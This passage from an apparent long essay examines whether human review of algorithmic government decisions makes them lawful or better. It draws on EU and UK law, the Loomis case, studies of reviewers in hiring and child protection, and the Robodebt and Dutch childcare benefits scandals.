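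None of the documents that require meaningful input defines it precisely, but Green finds three elements in them. The reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output. Ruth's official could arguably satisfy all three, because under the agency's rule the carer does not count as relevant information.

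The survey shows that human oversight had become a standard condition for using algorithms in government, but it can't show how common that condition was. Green kept only documents that discussed human oversight, so the survey would have missed a law that banned a practice outright without mentioning oversight. Eleven of the 20 documents in the first group are the GDPR, a related EU directive on policing, and national versions of the GDPR in eight member states and Britain, so those eleven largely reflect a single European choice. Ten of the 14 in the second group concern tools that he picked because they were controversial. The survey also mixes bills with laws in force, and it dates from 2022, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal and Britain still had its old Article 22.

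### State v. Loomis

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin case about COMPAS scores, Eric Loomis argued that a judge had violated due process by sentencing him to prison after seeing his score. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, relying on judges' discretion. It held that a score may inform a sentence but not determine it, and that judges must see a list of concerns about the tool alongside the score. Green notes that Indiana's highest court had reasoned similarly in 2010, when it trusted trial judges to give such tools appropriate weight.

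Green thinks the Wisconsin court's reasoning was circular. The court praised risk scores for helping judges reach better decisions, but upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge "would have imposed the same sentence" without the score. Green argues that a tool can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that isn't allowed to change any.

The court can probably escape the contradiction. Appeal courts often uphold a decision because the disputed factor made no difference in that case, which doesn't commit them to saying that it must never make a difference. A score can also change a sentence without determining it. Suppose a judge is undecided between prison and probation for a thief with a job and a long record, and a low score leads the judge to choose probation. The score changed the sentence, but the judge also relied on the job and could still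 have chosen prison.

Under this reading, though, a high score could also lead the same judge to choose prison. The thief would then be in prison because of the score, and this would be lawful because the judge was free to ignore it. That may be acceptable if the score is a fair reason for prison. But if the score is high mainly because the police patrol the thief's neighbourhood heavily, the judge's freedom to ignore it doesn't help him when the judge relied on it. Green also doubts that judges can limit a score's influence as the court wanted, which is a question for experiments.

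The court's treatment of Loomis's sentence reverses the comparison in Ruth's case. The court relied on the fact that the same judge would have imposed the same sentence without the algorithm. Under Article 22, by contrast, showing that a human would have reached the same result doesn't make a solely automated decision lawful.

### Practices that a reviewer cannot make lawful

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act outright bans selling or using AI systems for certain practices. One is social scoring, which means evaluating people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly because of the score. The ban applies only if the treatment occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to what the person did.

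According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban on social scoring can apply even when a public authority combines the score with a human assessment, provided the score plays a sufficiently important role in the final decision. In one example, a welfare agency estimates the risk of fraud from irrelevant facts, such as whether a claimant has an internet connection or a spouse of a certain nationality. The practice is still illegal if an official reads the file, agrees that the claimant looks suspicious and stops the payments. An agency that estimated the risk from lawfully collected data about the benefit itself could be acting legally, because legality depends on the grounds for the treatment rather than on who approved it.

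But the ban applies only to AI systems. If officials kept the same facts on index cards and drew the same conclusions from them, Article 5 would not prohibit it, although data protection or discrimination law might. Somebody who thinks a machine's judgment of a person is worse than a human's could therefore cite the ban too.

The Act does allow "high-risk" systems on certain conditions, including human oversight under Article 14. The overseers must be competent and trained, understand what the system can and can't do, guard against automation bias, and be able to intervene or stop the system. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The bans in Article 5 already apply.

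Most practices that the Act forbids remain forbidden even with better oversight, though crime prediction looks like an exception.

### Predicting who will commit a crime

Article 5(1)(d) forbids using an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The reason given in the Act's preamble is that we should judge people by what they have actually done. The ban doesn't apply to a system that supports a human assessment of somebody's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

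A police force cannot use this exemption just by having an officer agree with the software. Suppose a system marks Karim as a likely terrorist because of his age, nationality, address, marital status and type of car, and an officer reads the printout and agrees. In Article 5(1)(d), "solely" describes what the prediction is based on, and this one is still based only on Karim's profile. The GDPR uses the word to describe how a decision was made, so a person's involvement can stop it from applying there.

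The police need facts before they can qualify for the exemption. In one of the European Commission's examples, they already suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because of conversations about buying weapons in dark web chat groups. An AI system then helps by combining information about places with records of the suspects' number plates. The exemption also requires a human assessment, but the facts are why it seems reasonable to investigate these two and not Karim.

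The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likens the exemption to the GDPR's right to human intervention, and stresses that the human must contribute to the decision, not just exercise symbolic control. It also emphasises that the ban is narrow. Police may still predict which streets will have burglaries, and authorities may predict who will commit administrative offences. If Ruth's agency used software to predict which claimants would report their income late, Article 5(1)(d) would not apply unless late reporting was a crime.

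Another of the European Commission's examples is harder to reconcile with judging people by what they have done. A judge deciding whether to detain someone accused of a serious crime until trial must consider, among other things, whether they would commit another. The judge uses a tool trained on the criminal histories, age groups, social behaviour, incomes and employment status of people in similar cases. The guidelines place this use outside the ban. Facts presumably link the accused to the first crime, but those facts may be little help in predicting a second. If unemployed defendants in the data reoffended more often, an unemployed defendant might stay in jail partly for that reason.

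If a court detained people automatically on the strength of such a score, the ban would probably apply. It doesn't apply once a judge assesses the charge and the evidence and uses the score as support. A defendant might be detained for just as long either way. The Commission's example includes a human, but it isn't certain that the judge makes the legal difference. Under the guidelines, other real and substantial elements could also take a prediction outside the ban, and software might take the evidence into account too.

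A tool that falls outside the ban can still work badly. The guidelines' passage on the opportunities such systems offer cites OxRec, which the Dutch probation service used to predict reoffending. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation found that OxRec had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The service had been using it about 44,000 times a year, and the justice ministry told the service to adjust the tool or stop using it.

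### Acts that no procedure can justify

American constitutional law comes closer than the AI Act to the principle that some acts are wrong whatever the procedure. The Constitution forbids the government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property "without due process of law". This clause mostly requires fair procedures, such as a hearing. But in *Daniels v. Williams* (1986), the Supreme Court said that it also bars certain government actions "regardless of the fairness of the procedures used to implement them". Lawyers call this second limit substantive due process.

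The remark didn't help the man who had sued, a prisoner who slipped on a pillow that a deputy had left on the stairs, because the court held that carelessness alone didn't violate the clause. The court's example of a barred action came from *Rochin v. California* (1952), in which the police had a doctor pump a suspect's stomach to recover morphine capsules he had swallowed. A second doctor's approval or a careful review of the suspect's file probably wouldn't have saved the conviction.

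Critics say substantive due process makes no sense, because a clause about process can't forbid what the government does with impeccable process. The legal scholar John Hart Ely compared the phrase to "green pastel redness". Critics also call the doctrine undemocratic, because unelected judges have to choose which liberties it protects, since the Constitution doesn't list them. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court used it to strike down a limit on bakers' working hours, a decision that later judges came to regard as a serious mistake. Defenders reply that a command to torture somebody after a hearing can't be "due process of law", and that majorities sometimes need restraining.

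This dispute is mainly about what one clause means and who should enforce moral limits on government. A legislator who thinks judges invented the doctrine can still vote to ban stomach-pumping, whether or not the person gets a hearing. So the objection could be right about the American Constitution without showing that a good enough procedure can justify any act.

The doctrine probably wouldn't help Ruth, because American courts generally hold that the Constitution gives nobody a right to government aid. Procedural due process might get her a hearing, where she could dispute the pension figure but not the rule.

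### From lawful to right

Until 5 February 2026, a British company could not lawfully leave a significant decision about a customer to software unless an exception applied. From that date it usually could, if it offered the new safeguards. Few people would say that the change in the law made such decisions morally better. We can rarely tell from a law's wording why it requires a human reviewer. The legislature may expect the reviewer to catch mistakes, it may think we owe people a human decider, or it may have chosen a reviewer as a compromise that enough members would vote for.

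The CJEU says Article 22 is meant to protect people against the particular risks of automated processing, such as errors and discrimination. On that account, human review is a precaution, like supervising a trainee surgeon. This gives Article 22 a moral justification even if a human's approval doesn't make a harmful decision acceptable.

The two kinds of law are also compatible. Laws like Article 22 mostly restrict decisions that would be acceptable if a human took part. Bans like the one on social scoring cover treatment that lawmakers object to for other reasons, which still apply when a human is involved. The bans aren't absolute, however. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the AI Act doesn't apply to national security, so a state may use an otherwise forbidden kind of crime prediction for that purpose. That exemption depends on the purpose of the prediction, regardless of who reviews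 it.

None of these laws helps Ruth much. Reducing a payment by a fixed formula is not social scoring, and nobody has predicted that she will commit a crime. Data protection law might entitle her to have a person look at her file, but in the second version of her case a person already has. Disability discrimination law may give her a better chance. A court could ask whether it is justifiable to treat money that a disabled person must spend on care as money she could spend on rent, and the official's signature would not affect the answer.

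## Experiments and field studies of human reviewers

Legislatures that require human review usually hope reviewers will catch mistakes. Whether review reduces the number of wrong decisions depends on how many mistakes reviewers catch, how many they introduce, and how many wrong decisions they have the power to change.

### Mistakes removed and mistakes added

Suppose an agency's software makes 10,000 decisions about who keeps a benefit, and 2,600 of them are wrong. Of these, 600 are application errors, where the software misapplied the rule or had the facts wrong, and 2,000 are rule errors, where the rule itself requires a wrong decision. A reviewer who can only enforce the rule, and who catches half of the application errors, reduces the number of wrong decisions to 2,300. Even a reviewer who caught every application error would leave the 2,000 rule errors in place.

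Reviewers also overturn correct decisions. If the reviewer who catches half of the application errors also reverses 5% of the correct decisions, that adds 370 wrong decisions and raises the total to 2,670, which is more than the software would have produced without a reviewer.

| Reviewer (invented figures) | Application errors left | Rule errors left | New wrongs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,600 |
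| Catches half of application errors | 300 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,300 |
| Applies the rule perfectly | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Catches half, wrongly reverses 5% of sound decisions | 300 | 2,000 | 370 | 2,670 |
| The same, but may depart from the rule and corrects a tenth of rule errors | 300 | 1,800 | 370 | 2,470 |

In general, let *A* be the number of application errors, *B* the number of rule errors and *S* the number of sound decisions. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of the application errors and a share *k* of the rule errors, and wrongly reverses a share *w* of the sound decisions. The number of wrong decisions after review is then

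(1 − *c*)*A* + (1 − *k*)*B* + *wS*

and review reduces the total only if *cA* + *kB* is greater than *wS*.

For a reviewer who can only enforce the rule, *k* is zero. In the example, the reviewer corrects 300 errors but may also wrongly reverse some of the 7,400 sound decisions, and does more harm than good once *w*, the share wrongly reversed, passes about 4.1%. Better software leaves the reviewer less room for error. If the software made only 60 application errors, the same reviewer would correct 30 of them, and wrongly reversing 0.4% of the sound decisions would cancel the benefit.

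Some decisions are also sound only by luck, as when a clerk's typing error would have saved Ruth's top-up. A reviewer who enforces a bad rule in such a case adds to *w* despite doing the job perfectly.

The formula counts every wrong equally, which is rarely realistic. Stopping a payment that someone needs for food is much worse than paying someone else £10 too much. An agency might reasonably accept 370 small overpayments to restore 300 people's food money. So even if Huq is right that human review generally adds more errors than it removes, review could still be worthwhile where the errors it removes are the serious ones.

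### Professionals who oversee biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people stop an AI from discriminating. In the summer of 2023 it recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues explain in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done more sums or repaid more.

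Of the participants, 460 chose without help, and 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate.

Despite that warning, participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as others followed the fair one. Participants without AI advice tended to favour women. Those advised by the fair AI did not, and those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also led people to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove bias about nationality.

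However, even when the AI graded one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when available evidence shows it is wrong.

People who mostly ignored the advice still absorbed its prejudice, because even a weak influence has a large effect if it always goes the same way. Suppose employers choose between a man and an equally good woman 10,000 times, and an AI recommends the man every time. If they follow it 55% of the time, they hire 5,500 men and 4,500 women.

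Whichever AI they had, most participants would have earned more by always following it. In terms of the formula, they overrode many recommendations that were good by the standard of the task and few of the discriminatory ones.

Participants may have discriminated partly because it served their goal. On the researchers' data, the generic models predicted performance correctly about 91% of the time and the fair ones about 85%, though both figures may be too high because the sample was small and the researchers kept no separate data for a final test. If an employer's rule is to hire whoever will probably produce most, a recommendation that uses gender to predict output may apply the rule correctly. The wrong is then an error in the rule itself, and a reviewer who accepts the rule has no reason to object. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants said they saw their role as representing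 their employer, and they expressed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the project, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and "may even perpetuate it". The experiment supports this for reviewers who, like the participants, have no more information than the AI. The researchers deliberately gave the AI and the professionals the same facts about each applicant, so a professional who suspected a bad recommendation couldn't check it independently by phoning a former employer or asking about a gap in a CV.

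*No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment from the University of Washington, found people much more compliant. Participants screened job candidates with advice from an AI that favoured some races over others. According to *BiasLab* (2026), a paper about bias in language models used for personnel decisions, people chose the candidates the AI favoured up to 90% of the time, but chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates without AI. Although 90% is the top of a range and not an average, it is far above 55%.

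The design of the Commission's experiment may explain some of this difference. Before participants saw any applicants, they had to state which kinds of people they preferred, and then saw those preferences in a table. Employers don't usually do this before reading CVs, and it might make people more willing to disagree with a machine.

### When people defer and when they don't

Older research also found both too much trust in automated systems and too little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews work on automation bias, much of it about pilots in highly automated cockpits. The paper distinguishes errors of omission, in which someone overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which someone acts on a mistaken recommendation and disregards evidence against it, for example by giving a patient an unnecessary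 invasive test. Time pressure and complicated tasks seem to make people rely too much on the system, while having to account to others for their decisions seems to make them more careful.

According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where a person could in principle find out the truth, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where even a good system will often be wrong. People who see an algorithm make mistakes tend to lose trust in it, even when it still predicts better than they do. The Commission's results fit this pattern, since the professionals in its study were forecasting and often ignored good advice. The Washington results fit less well, because choosing whom to hire is also largely a forecast.

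Courts also use forecasts. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen published online experiments in which people assessed defendants with the help of risk scores. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of findings from this line of research, people who see a machine's prediction may do better than they would unaided, but they still do worse than the prediction alone and may use it in ways that widen racial disparities. In the formula's terms, they reverse too many good predictions for each bad one they catch. However, the participants in online experiments are not judges, and their mistakes don't send anyone to jail.

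Field studies suggest that judges can respond differently to lenient and harsh mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research from Maryland, where human errors had made some recommended sentences wrong. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations and tended to discount mistakenly harsh ones. A single figure for the share of mistakes caught would hide this difference, and these judges were fairly good reviewers if we are concerned only with harsh mistakes.

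### Staff who overrode miscalculated scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch application errors comes from an accident with the child-protection risk tool in Allegheny County. Since August 2016, the software has shown the county's hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a report. It uses county records, such as earlier reports and criminal history, to estimate how likely the children are to go into care or to be reported again. At the highest scores, the screen labels an investigation "mandatory", although staff can decline one if a supervisor agrees.

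For a time, a technical fault made the software read some of those records as zeros, so it displayed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff did, using 11,802 reports from before and after the software arrived. The county's formula had not changed and only its inputs were wrong, so this was almost a pure test of application errors.

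Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They therefore rejected 43% of the mistaken labels, but they also rejected about a third of all mandatory labels. This suggests that they often rejected a mistaken label because they thought a visit unnecessary, not because they had noticed anything odd about the score. There is stronger evidence that staff caught errors when scores were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and only about 30% of the rest. When investigators visited, they accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, against 15% of the others. Staff appear to have picked out families who needed help even though the score understated their risk.

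Staff could do this partly because they heard what the caller said and could look up the original records, which were still correct. They had also learned the job before the software existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the score came without an explanation and are unsure whether one would have helped. A list of the faulty inputs might have exposed the problem, or it might have looked convincing enough that staff stopped opening the records.

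The accident has limits as an experiment. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the staff rarely faced an absurd recommendation. The researchers also studied the events afterward, so they couldn't vary the conditions to find out which ones mattered.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screeners, finds that less experienced workers' decisions follow the algorithm's scores more closely than the decisions of senior workers who had done the job without it. That isn't necessarily a fault, since the scores are usually informative. But if people learn to recognise a bad score by making decisions unaided, an agency will lose its good reviewers as they retire, and the successes of 2016 and 2017 may be hard to repeat.

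### Racial gaps in child protection

Staff in Allegheny County may also have reduced a racial disparity produced by the formula itself. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy under which the software decided alone and ordered an investigation whenever the risk score was high. They first reported that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 20 percentage points under that policy and 9 under the staff's decisions. After the county sent them corrected data, they repeated the analysis and got a similar result, reported in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

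| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the software | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the software | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Software alone (imaginary) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The software's decisions alone would have led to more investigations of both Black and white children, but that doesn't fully explain the wider racial gap. Black children would have been about 36% more likely than white children to be investigated, compared with about 16% more likely under the staff's decisions.

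Cheng and colleagues also watched the staff at work and interviewed them, and found that staff looked at the whole case and made allowances for what they saw as the software's limitations. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by members of the research team, describes a worker who checked parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. In that worker's view, a prison term from ten years ago had "nothing to do with what's going on today". The worker objected to counting the record but did not dispute its accuracy, so a reviewer who could only check whether the software had applied its formula correctly would have had to accept the score. These workers had a *k* above zero in the formula for review.

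The smaller gap doesn't show that the staff were right, because a smaller gap isn't always fairer. If Black children in the county are in more danger, perhaps as a result of poverty, investigating both groups equally often would leave more Black children unprotected. Whether the software or the staff were more accurate depended on the data. In the first analysis, the software alone was right for 51.0% of children and the staff for 46.5%. In the second, the staff were right for 50.4% and the software for 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think they can say which was more accurate. Accuracy is also hard to measure because investigating a family affects whether the child goes into care, which is one of the outcomes the software tries to predict.

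The table also shows that staff had much the same racial gap before the software arrived. They prevented the effect of a policy the county never adopted, which was to let the software decide alone. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the comparison with software alone "purely theoretical", so they compare decisions before and after the software's introduction, using records from 2010 to 2020. They find that the software reduced the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. They also report fewer needless investigations and fewer missed cases for both Black and white children, judged by which children the county later removed.

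Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the software, which is a reason to want others to confirm the result. Stapleton and colleagues' before-and-after figures show the gap in investigations falling by only 0.7 points, though over a shorter period. More importantly for the question of review, Rittenhouse and colleagues measured the effect of adding software to human decisions, whereas someone deciding whether to add a reviewer to an automated system needs to know what the reviewer would contribute.

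Human discretion can also increase racial inequality. Cheng and colleagues contrast their findings with a 2019 study by Alex Albright of bail in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations based on risk scores. The judges departed from these in ways that made bail decisions more racially unequal than the recommendations, and more unequal than judges' decisions had been before. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this partly to judges overriding low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. Judges' freedom to depart from a score, which the Wisconsin court relied on when it upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, seems to have contributed to the inequality in Kentucky.

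### What staff know and the software doesn't

A randomised trial in Colorado gives the strongest recent evidence that people and software can work well together. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied child protection teams in one of the state's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five people decided whether to investigate each case. For each of 4,681 children, the trial randomly assigned whether the team could see a risk score from 1 to 20, which estimated how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. Teams were free to ignore the score.

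The researchers then followed the children through hospital records. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. They also did 0.05 standard deviations better on a broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment, a small difference that was barely statistically significant. The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score.

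But the teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the scores. The improvement came from choosing better among children with similar scores. Grimon and Mills examined the teams' notes and found that teams with the score wrote more about who was in the family and what had recently changed. They suggest that the software saved the teams the work of piecing together a long history, which left more attention for the new allegation.

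The software used past records and had no access to that allegation. A child with no history would therefore get a low score even if the caller described clear sexual abuse, which state law required the county to investigate. A child with a long history might get a high score when the caller was describing something that was not abuse or neglect. A team that had heard the call could correct both mistakes. The benefits were also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those the team discussed for at least 15 minutes.

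The trial could not directly compare human review with software alone, because the law did not allow Grimon and Mills to let the software decide. They instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They also assumed, in the software's favour, that children whom only the staff would have visited were not harmed by being skipped. Even so, the real teams with access to the score did slightly better. The difference in harm was too small to distinguish from chance under realistic assumptions, so their conclusion that the combination "would outperform" automation is stronger than this result warrants. Their evidence on fairness is better. Software alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided staff did, with no sign that this would have protected those children better.

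Grimon and Mills connect their findings to a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of many experiments on people working with AI. They read it as showing that a person and a machine together are more likely to outperform either one alone when the person is better at the task, or at some part of it, and knows where that advantage lies. The Colorado teams knew they had heard the call and the software hadn't. The professionals in the Commission's experiment had no such advantage and did badly.

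Ruth's official is a mixed case on this test. The official has her bank record, which the software may never have received, and could well catch a wrong pension figure. But the official is not allowed to act on anything the file shows about the carer, so better information raises *c* but leaves *k* at zero.

### Decisions that review leaves unchanged

A researcher needs a standard for the right decision before saying that a reviewer corrected or caused an error. The Commission's experiment used money earned, and the Colorado trial used hospital visits. The Allegheny studies mostly used removal from home or whether investigators accepted a case for services. These measures are sensible for most purposes, but none of them shows how many rule errors a system makes. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge critics who think that debating the accuracy and fairness of such software misses the deeper faults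 in child protection. If the critics are right and a county often removes children when their parents mainly need money, then a reviewer who perfectly predicts removals will be rated as making no errors, even while approving wrongful removals. Someone has to supply *B* by moral argument, and in the invented example, rule errors made up most of the wrong decisions.

Reviewers also agree with the software in many cases, and these studies treat the agreements as cases where nothing happened. Suppose a teacher reports that a boy has come to school with a burn. In one county, a team discusses the report for ten minutes and sends an investigator. In another, software sends the investigator at the same hour without discussion. Both counties record one investigation, and if the visits go the same way, the hospital records will match too.

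Those who think the boy's family were owed a human decision will say that something was missing in the second county, and those who accept the independence claim will deny it. More data of this kind won't settle the disagreement. An agency could randomly choose 1,000 people in Ruth's position, have an official read half of the files, and make the same £300 cut to everyone. If the reading had no other effect, both groups would lose the same hours of care, as both sides would have predicted.

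## Inquiries into government systems that did harm

Most experiments on reviewers take the agency's rule as given. Courts and public inquiries can ask whether the rule was lawful or fair, and can make officials explain what they knew about it. We can ask four questions about each of five government systems that courts, inquiries or journalists have examined. What did the government do to people? Was the rule wrong, or did somebody misapply it? Which humans reviewed the system or its outputs? What changed when the government added or removed human review?

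### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It relied heavily on a method called income averaging.

Suppose Mia does casual work at a ski resort. Under a simplified version of the real rules, she can claim a benefit of $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in that fortnight. For 13 fortnights of the year she earns $1,400 a fortnight and claims nothing. For the other 13 the resort has no work for her, so she truthfully reports no earnings and receives the full $500 each fortnight.

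The tax office's figure for Mia is her total for the year, $18,200. Averaging spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned $700 in each of them, including those when she had no work. Someone who earns $700 should get only $200, because half of the $600 above the threshold comes off the benefit. The agency therefore concludes that it overpaid Mia by $300 in each of 13 fortnights, and demands $3,900 that she does not owe.

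Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but the wrong one for people with irregular work, who are also likely to need benefits for part of the year.

A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes published its findings on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. In her preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, Holmes calls income averaging "patently unreliable" when an agency uses it without other evidence. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* adds in its summary that the scheme's use of averaging broke the law on calculating income.

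Mia's debt is an application error if the rule we mean is the law, which was based on her earnings in each fortnight, because the agency got those earnings wrong. If we mean the agency's own method, the debt is a rule error, because the software did what its designers intended. An official who checked the debt against that method would have divided $18,200 by 26, got $700, and approved it.

So a human using averaging alone would not have raised a lawful debt either, because the law was about what Mia earned. An early name for the scheme was "PAYG Manual Intervention Process", according to Services Australia, the agency that now runs the benefits system (PAYG is the Australian system for collecting tax from wages). When the government dropped these debts in 2020, it promised to refund repayments on any debt based "wholly or partially" on averaging, according to an Ombudsman's report that the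 law blog barnoldlaw (2021) reproduces. Refunds therefore depended on how the agency had calculated a debt, regardless of who had looked at it.

A person could have helped Mia by using a different method, such as asking the resort for her payslips. Before Robodebt, compliance officers manually reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to the Commission's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The Commission described the automation that followed as "extremely rigid" and able to take only specific, predefined actions on the data it received. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes these passages, along with the Commission's view that a trustworthy system needs "human agency at its centre".

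Taking officers out of the process also let the agency pursue more people. It pursued more than 400,000 in about four and a half years, or roughly 90,000 a year, over four times the number of files officers used to review annually. Even careless review would have slowed the scheme, since an officer can get through only so many files. That is a serious practical reason for keeping humans involved, but it doesn't count against the independence claim, because a slower scheme would have had different effects.

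Other people reviewed the design before the scheme began and noticed that the method was wrong, but the government went ahead anyway. *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in the lawyers' magazine LSJ, describes how one government department repeatedly told another in January and February 2015 that the plan needed a change in the law. On 20 February the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned the possible need for one. The Commission found that the proposal later put to cabinet was misleading.

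Tribunals also rejected income averaging in numerous decisions while the scheme was running, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. If Mia had appealed, she would have had a good chance of getting her $3,900 debt cancelled. But the agency kept sending the same sort of demand to people who didn't appeal.

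The government might instead have taken the department's advice and asked Parliament to change the law. If Parliament had agreed, later debts like Mia's might have been lawful, and a tribunal might have had to uphold them. But it is hard to see how that would have made it fair to tell her, years later, to repay money she had lived on when she had no other income.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

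Australian tribunals rejected the agency's method, but the highest Dutch administrative court upheld the tax office's approach for years. The office paid parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2012, it treated parents as fraudsters if they filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of the cost themselves, and it regarded dual nationality as grounds for suspicion. It then took away their allowance without giving reasons. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) summarises these findings from a parliamentary committee.

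The tax office used an algorithm to build risk profiles to look for fraud. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which is mainly about a later system, says the resulting scandal involved nearly 35,000 parents wrongly accused over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over it in 2021. The software picked out applications, but officials handled the files and applied the rule on repayment.

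That rule was known as "all or nothing". Suppose Farah's childcare costs €12,000 a year. She gets an allowance of €10,000 and should pay the remaining €2,000, but she is short of money and pays only €1,700. An official might reasonably ask her for the missing €300 or reduce the allowance a little. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she has to pay back the whole €10,000.

If Farah did underpay, an official who demands the €10,000 has applied the rule correctly to true facts, so this is a rule error. Calling her a fraudster is a further wrong, because she didn't try to deceive anyone. If the tax office checked her file because she has two nationalities, it also discriminated against her.

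Fixing only one of these problems would have left the others. If the tax office had picked files by lottery, it would have had a fair sample of parents, but someone in Farah's position would still have owed €10,000. If it had kept the risk profiles but dropped the all-or-nothing rule, a small mistake would have cost Farah only about €300, but the office would still have discriminated. An auditor who looked only at the algorithm might have found the discrimination but missed the all-or-nothing rule that ruined people.

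Parents could appeal to judges who didn't work for the tax office. But the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, approved the all-or-nothing approach for years. *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (NL Times, 2024) reports that a second parliamentary inquiry found the court had done so despite knowing the "disastrous consequences". The inquiry also blamed the lower house of parliament for approving "poor laws" and then failing to correct them.

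The court apologised in 2021. DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims* (2021) quotes Bart Jan van Ettekoven, who chaired the court's administrative law department, as saying that the judges "took a strict line for too long" and should have protected parents better. This suggests the law had left them room to be less strict. If so, the judges were reviewers with independence and power, and they still failed these parents because they had accepted the rule that was causing the harm.

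The case is therefore evidence that even careful, unhurried review can let rule errors through. Things finally changed because members of parliament examined what the rule had done to thousands of families, instead of whether one family had complied with it. *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (DutchNews, 2020) reports that the first inquiry found ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part in the harm they might have stopped.

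### The immigration detention tool

Since 2013, officers at U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have used a risk assessment tool to help decide whether to detain people they have arrested or release them until an immigration hearing. Officers had the power to ignore the tool. Koulish and Evans explain in *Punishing with impunity* that the government meant the tool to reduce detention by reserving it for people who might flee or hurt somebody.

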